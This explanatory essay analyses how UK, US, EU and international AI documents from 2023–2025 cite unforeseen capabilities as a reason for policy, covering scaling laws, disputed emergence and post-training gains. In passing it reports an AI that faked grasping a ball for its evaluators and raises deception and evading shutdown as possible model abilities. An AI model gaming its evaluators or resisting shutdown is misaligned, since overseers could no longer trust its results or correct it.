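# Unforeseen AI capabilities as a justification in government and intergovernmental AI documents, 2023–2025

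## What does it mean to call an AI capability unforeseen, and how can its weight in a document be judged?

Between 2023 and 2025, several governments and international bodies stated in official documents that nobody could reliably foresee what the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models would be able to do, and gave this as a reason to act. Five sets of documents shaped the discussion. The British government published the discussion paper *Frontier AI* in October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The paper uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The governments at the summit issued the Bletchley Declaration, and at almost the same time President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in the United States. The European Union adopted rules for general-purpose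 AI models with "systemic risk" as part of its AI Act in 2024. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the summit and first came out in full in January 2025.

An unforeseen capability is something an AI model can do that its developers or observers did not predict. This definition does not specify who failed to predict it, when, or from what information, and people use the phrase to mean at least four different things. The evidence is strong for some of these and contested for others, and they call for different responses from a government.

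### How developers train a large model

Most of the models at issue are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, developers run an enormous body of text through the model, split into words or fragments of words called tokens. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. In the second phase, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on smaller, curated collections of text to steer it towards particular tasks and ways of answering.

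Developers choose an AI model's learning procedure and data, but they don't write in rules of grammar or a method for adding numbers. They test the finished model to find out what it can do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

What developers can predict very well is how good the model will be at the training task itself. The usual measure is the loss: the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Lower is better, and zero would mean certainty every time. Loss falls as developers add parameters, text and training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large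 Generative Models*, compare the three to ingredients in a chemical reaction: if one runs short, adding more of the others brings little. If all three grow in proportion, loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form

L(C) = a·C^b + c

where C is training compute, b is a negative number, so that the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. A developer estimates a, b and c from small, cheap runs and then reads off the loss of an expensive one. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 shortly after the run had started, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and the final loss landed very close to the curve.

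Predicting a model's loss does not settle what the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over everything in the text, from spelling and French verbs to sums and computer code. Any single skill contributes little to that average and can change quickly while the average hardly moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than as a seasonal average. Broad averages of test scores do tend to rise as loss falls, which is why companies are willing to pay for larger models. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes some individual tests on which results improve steadily with scale, some on which they level off and some on which they get worse.

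Capabilities that are "harder to predict" can sometimes still be forecast. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method worked only for problems that every smaller model could solve at least once, given enough attempts, because there is no trend to extend if the smaller models all score zero.

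### Four meanings of "unforeseen"

A capability may be unforeseen because nobody could reliably predict it before training. The GPT-4 report gives an example a page after its successful forecasts. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds, regardless of how the bet turned out. Among smaller models, scores had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from those models would have wrongly predicted a poor score. OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

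Calling a capability unforeseen can also mean that it appeared suddenly as scale grew. The standard example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's model family of 2020. According to Ganguli and colleagues, versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time and the largest, with 175 billion, 80%. Accuracy stayed nearly flat over several orders of magnitude of scale, then rose sharply.

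A capability can also turn up only after developers have tested or released a finished model, because their testing missed it. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before each answer of an OpenAI model that was already trained. Its score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. This is a post-training enhancement, a gain in ability after the main training run through better prompts, tools, fine-tuning or surrounding software. Such gains are common. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed a range of them and estimated that matching the improvement through more training would have taken more than five times the original compute for most, and more than twenty times for some. Fine-tuning typically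 cost under 1% as much as the original training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attributed a growing share of all improvement to techniques applied after initial training.

In the remaining sense, a capability is unforeseen if it arrives sooner than experts expected. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran forecasting competitions in which people bet money on how well language models would do on particular tests. CSET reports that the forecasts made in 2021 fell far short of what models achieved by 2022, while those made in 2022 for the following year were much closer. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) concludes from evidence of this kind that experts have often expected less progress than then occurred. One bad year followed by a better one is weak evidence that experts consistently underestimate progress,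 but it is good evidence that forecasters badly underestimated it at least once.

A capability can be unforeseen in one of these senses but not in the others. It can arrive earlier than expected even if the model itself is well understood. CSET separates an economic question (how large a model will companies train next year?) from a scientific one (given its size, what will it be able to do?). Forecasters who know exactly what a model trained with a given amount of compute can do may still get the date wrong because a company spent more than they expected. A skill can also improve gradually and still surprise everybody if nobody thought to test for it. A sudden jump is in principle predictable if it depends on something that changes smoothly and that someone is measuring.

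The remedies differ too. If forecasts made before training fail, developers need to test the model during and after the run. If skills jump with scale, it helps to scale in smaller steps and test at each one. If users keep finding new abilities in old models, a single test before release will miss some of them, so monitoring has to continue afterwards. If progress is faster than experts expected, governments have a reason to prepare early and to write rules that officials can update quickly. A document that cites sudden jumps as its reason for monitoring models after release matches the reason poorly to the measure, even if both are sensible on their own.

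### Sudden jumps, and how much of the suddenness comes from the scoring

Most readers learned of the claim about sudden jumps through *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey by researchers mainly at Google. The UK paper of 2023 reprinted one of its figures. Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent when large models have it and smaller ones lack it. Plotted against scale, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it.

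Wei and colleagues collected results from several model families, most of them from few-shot prompting, where a tester puts a few worked examples before the question without training the model further. On an arithmetic test, GPT-3 scored close to zero until about 2·10^22 operations of training compute, and LaMDA, a Google model, until about 10^23. On a broad exam of 57 subjects, models below roughly 10^22 operations did no better than guessing. Some techniques showed the same pattern. Asking for intermediate steps in a maths problem helped only above about 10^23 operations, so a researcher who tried it on a small model would have concluded it was useless.

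A strong example of an unforeseen capability comes from a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size. Its developers thought the cause might be the model's design or its training objective, and suggested building a model differently. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, and it passed the test.

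Wei and colleagues cautioned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed. A smaller version of PaLM could handle fourteen tests that GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed, perhaps because of better training data. They also warned that strict scoring might make steady progress look like a jump.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed that warning into a full alternative explanation. The argument starts from the smooth fall in loss. Loss is minus the logarithm of the probability p of the right token, so p rises smoothly as loss falls. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and the tokens are independent, the chance of credit is p^L. For a ten-token answer, the numbers are as follows.

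| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of right tokens, out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Between the first and second rows, the model improves from five correct tokens to eight, but the strict score rises only to about one in nine. Between the second and third rows, the gain in correct tokens is half as large, but the strict score jumps to three in five. Judged by the last column alone, the model seems to suddenly gain the ability to do the task.

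A short test makes the problem worse. On 200 questions, a model in the first row would average 0.2 correct answers, and about four times out of five it would get none. The tester then records a zero and concludes that the model lacks the ability, when its correct answers are just too rare for a test of that length to detect reliably.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is an approximation, because tokens in a real answer aren't independent, and they checked it against data. They rescored GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. Scores then improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the strict rule. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200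 tests and the source of many of the published examples, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under just two scoring rules. One demands an exact match with the target text. The other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise, so with two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to one. They also produced artificial "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by defining a pass mark.

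*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, collects the main objections. One is that a smooth curve on the replacement metric, edit distance, may show little about arithmetic. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is only one token away by edit distance but wrong by 7,000. Another objection is that some jumps remain under gentler scoring. Wei and colleagues had already found sharp rises under partial-credit metrics in a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from phonetic script. The survey also cites 2024 experiments by Du and colleagues, who still saw jumps on multiple-choice exams when they used two continuous measures. CSET makes the practical objection that a model which almost completes a task is often not much more useful than one that fails, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one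 that matters.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities. Yet, according to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked the earlier survey. That overstates the paper's result even for sudden jumps, and the result has very little bearing on the other three meanings of "unforeseen".

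Researchers devised the smooth measures after they had seen the jumps, on tasks they already knew about. To predict a new ability with such measures before a large model is trained, someone has to guess which ability to look for, find a continuous measure of it and collect scores from small models. This is easy for three-digit sums. CSET's counterexample is a RAND Corporation study in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours drafting plans for a biological attack so that judges could compare them. It is hard to think of a partial-credit score on small models that could have replaced that comparison. The scoring rule also has nothing to do with abilities that people find in a finished model. Kojima marked the answers the same way before and after adding a sentence to the prompt, and the score still rose by 61 points. When experts expect progress later than it comes,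 their errors depend on money, data and new methods as much as on the shape of any curve.

Berti and colleagues (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, agree that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in capability but not others. Forecasting has improved for tests that already exist. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models measured amounts of help so that even small ones scored above zero, which cut the median error in predicting larger models' scores from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

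### What kind of document makes the claim

The effect of a sentence about unpredictability depends on the kind of document it appears in. A discussion paper is not binding, and the British one includes a notice that it "does not represent a policy position" of the government, so any influence it had came from persuading its readers.

A declaration is a political commitment between governments that no court enforces. Diplomats negotiate the wording until every signatory can accept it, and they rarely attach evidence. A sentence in a declaration is therefore good evidence of what governments were willing to say together, but it does little to show that the claim is true.

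An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the federal government. It binds the agencies it addresses, but it can impose requirements on private companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. A later president can revoke it by signing a new order.

An EU regulation is law in every member state as soon as it applies, and breaking it can lead to fines. The recitals at the front give the legislators' reasons. Judges use them to interpret unclear passages, but a recital creates no duties by itself. The duties come from the operative provisions, which are the articles and annexes that follow. A claim about unforeseeable capabilities in a recital explains a rule. It would become part of the law if it were written into an article, for example as a criterion for deciding which models the rule covers.

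A scientific report has no legal force, and its weight depends entirely on its evidence. Bengio and colleagues state that their report makes no specific policy recommendations, and its writers had full discretion over the content. Its findings justify a measure only when a government later relies on them. Readers can therefore fairly expect stronger evidence from a scientific report than from a declaration, but not a measure.

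### Five questions, and the removal test

Five questions bring out how much a claim about unforeseen capabilities contributes to a given document.

1. Which of the four meanings does the wording fit: impossible to predict before training, sudden with scale, found only after testing or release, or sooner than experts expected? Vague wording may fit several, and then it supports less than a reader might suppose.
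2. What evidence do its authors cite? A citation to work on sudden jumps doesn't establish that users will find new abilities after release.
3. Where does the sentence sit? It may stand in a preamble, a recital, an operative provision, a summary or a chapter of analysis.
4. What do the authors say it justifies? The answer may be more research, testing before release, reporting to a government, a new institution, or nothing in particular.
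5. Does the measure pass the removal test?

The removal test is to strike the claim of unforeseen capabilities from a document and check whether the measure still follows from the remaining reasons. If it does, the measure didn't depend on the claim. For example, a government might order companies to check new models for help with making biological weapons, because existing models already answer some dangerous questions and because nobody can foresee what the next ones will do. The order still makes sense without the second reason, since a known danger is reason enough to check. The government might also require companies to repeat the check every six months for models already on the market. The known danger supports the first check, but the case for repeating it on an unchanged model depends on the idea that people keep finding abilities that earlier tests missed. Without that idea, the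 second requirement loses most of its support. One document can contain both kinds of measure, so it makes sense to apply the test to each measure separately.

The test covers only the reasons stated in the document, and officials may have had others. A measure can pass the test even if the claim did much to win votes for it or speed it up, which only the history of the negotiations could reveal. When a measure has two sufficient reasons, striking either one changes nothing, though it would be odd to conclude that neither matters. Deciding whether a measure "still follows" also takes some judgement, particularly when the remaining reasons are broad ones, such as public safety, that could support almost any rule. In such cases it is more informative to ask whether the remaining reasons would lead to this particular measure, with its scope and timing, or only to some measure.

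## What did the UK discussion paper claim, and on what evidence?

The British government's claim that nobody can foresee what a large model will be able to do came from AI researchers, many of whom worked for the companies that build the models. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made the claim in 2022 in a paper written partly for policymakers. They argued that companies have good reason to keep building larger models because overall improvement is predictable. They also argued that companies release each model without knowing everything it can do, because they can't predict its particular skills.

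In the researchers' experience, sudden jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but weren't especially rare. They also stressed that a language model accepts any input, so some skills stay hidden until someone happens to ask for them. To show this, they had language models predict whether people arrested in Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime, a task developers hadn't built them for. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program for criminal defendants. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted a new offence more than twice as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The researchers opposed using language models for this purpose, but chose the example because it showed a harmful skill that nobody had aimed for. Their recommendations included more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke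 harmful behaviour, and evaluation tools that search for new capabilities as well as measuring known ones.

Two papers in 2023 tied the claim to extreme dangers and to regulation. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) cited the Anthropic paper when they wrote that general-purpose systems tend to show "new and hard-to-forecast capabilities". They inferred that a company could unintentionally train a model skilled at deception, cyberattacks or weapons design, and proposed testing for such skills before, during and after training. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), listed unexpected dangerous capabilities first among three reasons for regulating, ahead of the difficulty of controlling a released model and the ease with which models spread. It proposed registration and reporting duties, and discussed licences. It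 defined a frontier model as one that *could* have dangerous capabilities, since many of its proposed rules would apply before anyone knows whether a model has them.

The UK government's discussion paper cites Shevlane and colleagues but neither of the other two papers, so its footnotes alone don't establish this route, but the people involved make it likely. Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper: Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Arvind Narayanan, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. Five of them had a connection with one of the two 2023 papers. Bengio and Christiano co-wrote the first, Hooker co-wrote the second, and Isaac and Solaiman appear in the acknowledgements. The reviewers only commented, and the government noted that the discussion paper does not represent their views, so their involvement doesn't show that they endorsed any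 particular sentence in it.

The government slightly changed the meaning of "frontier AI". Anderljung and colleagues had included danger in their definition, but the government defined the term only by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, which is closer to how Shevlane and colleagues had used "frontier".

### Claims about prediction

The government published the paper on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit. Its statements about prediction appear in the early chapters and the conclusion. The table sorts the main ones by the four meanings of "unforeseen".

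| Statement in the paper | Meaning of "unforeseen" | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance across many tasks improves "fairly predictably" with scale | None, since this much is predictable | Two studies of benchmark scores |
| Nobody can currently reliably predict which specific new capabilities a model will gain from more compute and data | Impossible to predict before training | No footnote |
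| Some capabilities showed no sign of improvement up to a certain scale, then rose quickly | Sudden with scale | Wei and colleagues, with Schaeffer and colleagues for the dispute |
| Current capabilities "may be greater than we have been able to assess" | Found only after testing or release | One footnote, to a paper about a failure |
| Recent progress surprised forecasters and machine learning experts | Sooner than experts expected | One footnote, to an essay |

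UK officials wrote that frontier AI had produced many surprising capabilities that developers didn't anticipate before training and that were "often only discovered by users after deployment". This claim was about particular skills. Officials also explained that developers can forecast how well a model will guess the next word, and they reprinted a graph in which scores on broad collections of tests rise with training compute. The claim combines two separate failures, failing to predict a skill before training and failing to find it before deployment. GPT-4's good score on the Hindsight Neglect task defied the trend among smaller models, but OpenAI discovered it by testing its own model. Users can also discover a skill that developers could have predicted if they had thought to ask about it. The claim has no footnote, so a reader can't tell which kind of case officials had in mind or how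 many they knew of.

The passage then discusses sudden jumps in capability. The officials cited the survey by Wei and colleagues, added that the interpretation of its examples is contested, and cited Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. The next sentence makes the main claim, that nobody can reliably predict which specific new capabilities a model will gain. It begins with "In any case", which separates the claim from the dispute about jumps, because even with perfect scoring, developers would still have to guess which skill to measure.

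The claim then has little support. It has no footnote of its own, and it is illustrated with the graphs from Wei and colleagues that the text has just called contested. The caption says that capabilities may appear "suddenly or unexpectedly", which treats the two words as near synonyms. Better evidence was available in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which officials cited for the model's exam results. The report contains both a successful forecast of GPT-4's programming scores and a failed extrapolation on Hindsight Neglect, which together would have shown what developers could and couldn't predict at the time.

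A later chapter does offer a reason why prediction is hard, which is that the hundreds of billions of numbers, or parameters, in a trained model don't correspond neatly to human concepts. Researchers studying how models work internally had so far explained only a small fraction of behaviours, in models much smaller than the ones on sale. This makes it plausible that nobody could work out a model's abilities by inspecting its parameters. It is less relevant to forecasting before training, when there are no trained parameters to inspect and developers have to rely on trends from smaller models.

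The paper also makes a stronger claim in its conclusion than in its body. The body states that "we cannot currently reliably predict" which *new* capabilities a model will gain. The conclusion, which is all that many readers of a government paper will have read, drops "currently", "reliably" and "new": "We cannot predict which specific capabilities will emerge as AI improves." OpenAI's programming forecast is a counterexample to the conclusion's version but not to the body's, because OpenAI's method worked only for problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

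### A footnote that points the other way

The government's evidence is weakest on testing. Under a heading about the possibility that frontier AI is more capable than evaluations indicate, officials wrote that researchers and users "frequently uncover surprising capabilities" that testing before release had missed. They cited only *The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, which reports that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". That finding is a limitation, so it is weak support for a claim about surprising capabilities.

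*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a follow-up study, describes the original experiment. The researchers had GPT-4 invent celebrity names and descriptions, and paired them at random so that no model could have been trained on these facts before. They then fine-tuned models on the resulting sentences. In one group of sentences the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, a model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) called this a "surprising failure" in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* and reduced it by training models on text in both directions.

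The footnote therefore supports the opposite of the sentence it is attached to, which is a warning that tests underestimate models. The experiment found that a model can repeat a fact perfectly and still lack an ability most people would assume comes with it, so an observer would have overestimated the model. Read generously, the result shows that people keep learning unexpected things about models after release, which is true. But it gives no reason to think that hidden abilities are more common than hidden gaps, and a regulator worried about danger needs to know which are more common.

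Further on, the government cites the same paper correctly, as an example of language models failing to apply their training data in very basic ways. An annex published on the same day cites it a third time, for the view that supposedly emergent skills may be memorised patterns. The first citation, as evidence of hidden abilities, may be a slip. Members of the same team published another paper that year, on models' awareness of their own situation, and the annex cites that paper in a passage on possible future capabilities.

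Good evidence for the original sentence existed, some of it in the government's own footnotes. In a section that the paper cites for a different point, Shevlane and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed what step-by-step prompting could do for it. They called this a "capability overhang", meaning that a model has abilities nobody has noticed yet. The government's notes also include cases from older systems. In 2017 researchers trained an AI to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human evaluators thought it had succeeded. The AI learned to place its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. In 2002 an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces its own signal, instead designed an antenna that picked up signals from its surroundings. Both systems met a target in a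 way their designers hadn't thought of, which is close to what the government wanted to show, although neither was a language model.

### Surprised forecasters

The government cited *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 essay by Ajeya Cotra, "and references therein" as evidence that progress had surprised forecasters and experts. This is weak support for a claim about a whole field, but the claim was true for the years in question, as Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 forecasting competition showed.

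The government also acknowledged forecasts that had been too high. In an earlier passage on the limitations of frontier AI, officials wrote that progress had greatly surpassed expert predictions in many domains "while underperforming in other areas", citing Cotra again and an analysis by Levermore that scored the forecasts in a 2016 survey of AI experts. Elsewhere they noted that people had often predicted imminent breakthroughs that never came. Together, these passages describe forecasters who err in both directions and had recently erred on the low side. The chapter on future progress opens with only the low-side errors. The summary that opens the chapter on current capabilities adds that these capabilities "have appeared faster than we expected", but doesn't mention any forecast that the government itself had made.

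The government also had a reason to expect progress to outrun forecasts. AI systems were already helping researchers write code, produce training data and improve the design of models. If they came to do much more of this work, very capable systems could arrive sooner than expected, leaving less time to prepare. This argument is about the pace of progress, so it would apply even if developers understood every model perfectly.

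### Models that improve after training

The government's best argument concerns what people add to a model after training, and it doesn't depend on sudden jumps or on anybody's forecasting record. Officials listed better prompts, tools, fine-tuning, teams of AI systems working together, and scaffolds, which are programs that organise the model's work, for example by making it plan a task and carry out the plan one step at a time.

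None of these requires much computing power compared with pre-training, so anyone with easy access to a finished model can improve it. A test before release measures only what the model could do with the prompts and tools the testers tried, and the model may later do more.

Each step has decent support. Officials cited research on step-by-step prompting and tool use, as well as a then-unpublished review by Davidson and colleagues. They also gave examples of language models working inside a scaffold. Some systems found specific information on the internet or solved complex problems in Minecraft, and one supported the synthesis of chemicals by searching the web and writing code to operate laboratory robots. The government also noted that these agents failed at most tasks and often got stuck in loops.

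In terms of the four meanings, these are abilities that people find only after testing or release. They differ from the cases that surprised everybody because by 2023 it was foreseeable that people would find some improvements to any popular model, though nobody could know which ones or how large they would be. A tester can prepare for that by trying the best known prompts and tools, leaving a margin for better ones, and testing again later. The argument also bears on how companies release models. The government pointed out that anyone can copy and fine-tune an openly released model, and that the release is permanent, whereas a company that offers access through its own servers can monitor use and withdraw the model. The government did not go on to recommend repeated testing or more caution about open release, which it described as essential for innovation and safety research.

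### The Government Office for Science on the same question

The UK government published *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) alongside the main paper. The Government Office for Science wrote it after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. It discusses prediction at greater length than the main paper.

One difference is who can't foresee AI capabilities. The main paper refers to a general "we", whereas the Office said that people inside the companies may be more certain about the next generation of models than anyone else, and that outsiders will continue to find it hard to monitor what is coming. It blamed this partly on secrecy about training data and a shortage of evaluation tools. A government could reduce this kind of unpredictability by requiring companies to share what they know. That would help only up to a point, since, according to the Office,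 even the builders cannot predict with certainty how their systems will develop.

The Office was more sceptical about emergence than the main paper. It reported the view that apparently new skills come from following instructions and matching patterns in the training data. Its experts also suggested that many "emergent" abilities at least lie within a model's expected domain, such as producing text. Yet the Office relied on emergence more heavily when discussing prediction. It argued that "detailed predictions will be difficult" as long as many experts interpret new capabilities as emerging with scale. This argument is odd, because how experts interpret a new skill doesn't affect how hard the skill was to predict. The main paper handles the dispute better by setting it aside with the words "In any case".

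The Office also doubted forecasts, writing that quantitative ones often overestimate or underestimate technological progress and may leave out factors such as regulation, public acceptance and what people achieve by combining AI systems. Its experts' estimates of when AI might match human performance across most cognitive tasks ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. It warned that many of those who expected this soon had a commercial interest in saying so, and that independent experts generally had no access to the inner workings of the models. The warning also applies to claims about surprising capabilities, since a reputation for building models with unexpected powers can help a company attract investment. That interest doesn't show that the claims are false, and making them also exposes a weakness, because the company is admitting that it can't say what its product will do.

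Because the Office couldn't predict how AI would develop, it wrote five plausible scenarios for 2030 to help policymakers find measures that would work in several of them. In "AI disappoints", developers fail to get far beyond the abilities of 2023. In "Unpredictable advanced AI", the surprise comes in the late 2020s, when open-source developers combine existing systems and tools into highly capable agents that need less compute and data, while a chip shortage holds back the large companies. This surprise results from the kind of improvement that the main paper described under prompts, tools and scaffolds, not from a sudden jump with scale. The officials deliberately left out any largely benign future because most of their experts thought policy intervention would be necessary. The UK government added a full report on the scenarios as Annex C in April 2025.

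The annex, unlike the main paper, also covers how unplanned abilities affect regulation. Experts disagreed about whether dangerous abilities, such as evading human attempts to shut a system down, could arise only by design or could also emerge unplanned. The Office observed that unplanned abilities are harder than designed ones to manage with traditional prohibitions. A ban on building a particular ability works on people who intend to build it, but officials also need some way to notice abilities that nobody intended. The Office listed measures that could help, including requiring companies to report the training of large models and to carry out safety assessments. These measures brought the annex closer to a policy than the main paper, although both open with a notice that they are not statements of government policy.

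### More research

In the main paper's introduction, the UK government wrote that it "believes more research into AI risk is needed" and that the paper explains why. The conclusion adds that countries should build a shared understanding of the risks and keep working together on safety. The paper proposes no duties for companies, no thresholds and no deadlines.

The call for research easily passes the removal test, because the paper gives several other reasons to fund it. Without the statements about unforeseen capabilities, the paper would still report that criminals were using AI to write malware and imitate voices, and that users could often get round a model's safeguards with simple tricks. It would also still describe safety testing as ad hoc and argue that companies don't bear the full cost of the harm they cause. The claim about unforeseen capabilities does affect what sort of research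 would be useful, since forecasting and better tests matter more if current methods miss capabilities. But the paper sets no research priorities, so this effect is slight.

Research is also the measure that needs the least proof, because ignorance is a good reason to find out more if the stakes may be high, even though it is a poor reason for a ban. The careless footnote to Berglund and colleagues is therefore less damaging than it would have been in support of a law. But officials overreached when they wrote in the conclusion that the risks require further research "regardless of likelihood". Governments have limited money and attention, so they must consider how likely a risk is when deciding how much of either to give it.

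### Speculative risks and present harms

Much of the criticism of the paper's approach concerned this choice of focus. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made the case before the paper came out, in a *Scientific American* article titled "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". They were writing about the wider debate, but their objection fits the paper and the summit well enough that officials cited the article. They cited it for the view that a focus on extreme risks distracts from present harms, and for scepticism about whether anybody can judge how plausible hypothetical scenarios are.

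The choice of subject gives the critics some support. The summit's scope excluded general-purpose models below the frontier, as well as narrow systems that the government considered low-risk. The government said the paper "focuses on evidence for risks" that frontier AI presents. The paper mentions that medical algorithms have misdiagnosed patients and that recommendation systems have spread extremist content, but it presents these as early signs of a larger problem, in the chapter on losing control of AI. In the UK government's Annex A, officials acknowledged that today's harms were very substantial but declined to discuss them in detail because other publications already had.

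The government replied partly through the order of the paper, which puts a chapter on societal harms, covering false information, lost jobs and bias, before the chapters on misuse and loss of control. Officials described loss of control as controversial and reported that many experts thought it very unlikely. They also tried to connect societal harms with loss of control, suggesting that a biased model is one kind of system that behaves in ways its developers didn't intend, so work on one problem may help with the other. The Office for Science conceded more, arguing that dealing with today's risks is good preparation for some future ones, and that concentrating on "unpredictable future risks" at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient. It said only that there was too little evidence to rule out a threat to humanity's existence.

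Both sides of this disagreement can appeal to unpredictability, so it doesn't settle the matter. If nobody can foresee what models will be able to do, critics can't be confident that the frightening abilities won't arrive, and those who are worried can't describe these abilities well enough to prepare for them specifically. Unpredictability gives most support to measures that would be useful either way, such as testing models for a wide range of abilities and monitoring how people use them after release. The argument that models can be improved cheaply after training is stronger than the others, since it concerns models that people were already using in 2023.

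## What did governments agree about unpredictability at Bletchley, and did later international texts repeat it?

On 1 November 2023, a week after the British discussion paper came out, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint statement at Bletchley Park. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The discussion paper had made several separate claims about prediction, but the declaration covered the subject in only part of one sentence.

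That sentence comes in the fourth paragraph, which is about frontier AI. The governments wrote that substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might do something other than what people want. They then wrote that "these issues" arise "in part because" frontier AI's capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

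### What the sentence commits its signatories to

"These issues" may refer only to loss of control, since the previous sentence uses "issues" in its phrase about control, or it may also include misuse, which that sentence mentions too. Either reading makes sense. A developer who doesn't know what a model can do can't design suitable restraints for it, and a criminal may find a dangerous ability before the company does. But unpredictability explains misuse less well, because much misuse involves well-known abilities, such as writing convincing emails.

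The Declaration's "therefore" presents poor understanding as the cause of poor prediction, which is often but not always right. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well but can't say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, without being able to explain how any of them worked inside, because it had a reliable trend to extend. Poor understanding makes prediction hard mainly where no such trend exists, as with a skill that every smaller model lacks. The Declaration has no citations, and the nearest thing to evidence for its inference from poor understanding to poor prediction is the discussion paper's remark that a model's parameters don't correspond neatly to human concepts.

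If capabilities are hard to predict because people don't understand them, research should make them easier to predict, and much of what the governments later promised was research.

The Bletchley Declaration is worded very cautiously. It describes capabilities as "hard" to predict, which allows for some successful predictions, and as not "fully" understood. It attributes the risks to these problems only "in part". OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's programming scores contradicts the unqualified "we cannot predict" in the UK paper's conclusion, but not the Bletchley wording.

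Of the four meanings of "unforeseen", the sentence comes closest to the one in which nobody can reliably predict a capability before training, but the governments didn't specify when prediction fails or which models' capabilities they meant. They had just defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities "present in today's most advanced models". If "those capabilities" are the ones today's models already have, "hard to predict" can only mean that they are hard to find by testing. If they are the capabilities of future models, it means that developers can't forecast them.

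The governments made no claim about sudden jumps in capability. They didn't mention thresholds or scale, and the word "emerge" appears once, in its everyday sense. The dispute between Wei and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues over whether jumps are real therefore has no bearing on the Declaration. In a separate sentence, the governments cited AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change" and accelerating investment as reasons why a better understanding of the risks was "especially urgent".

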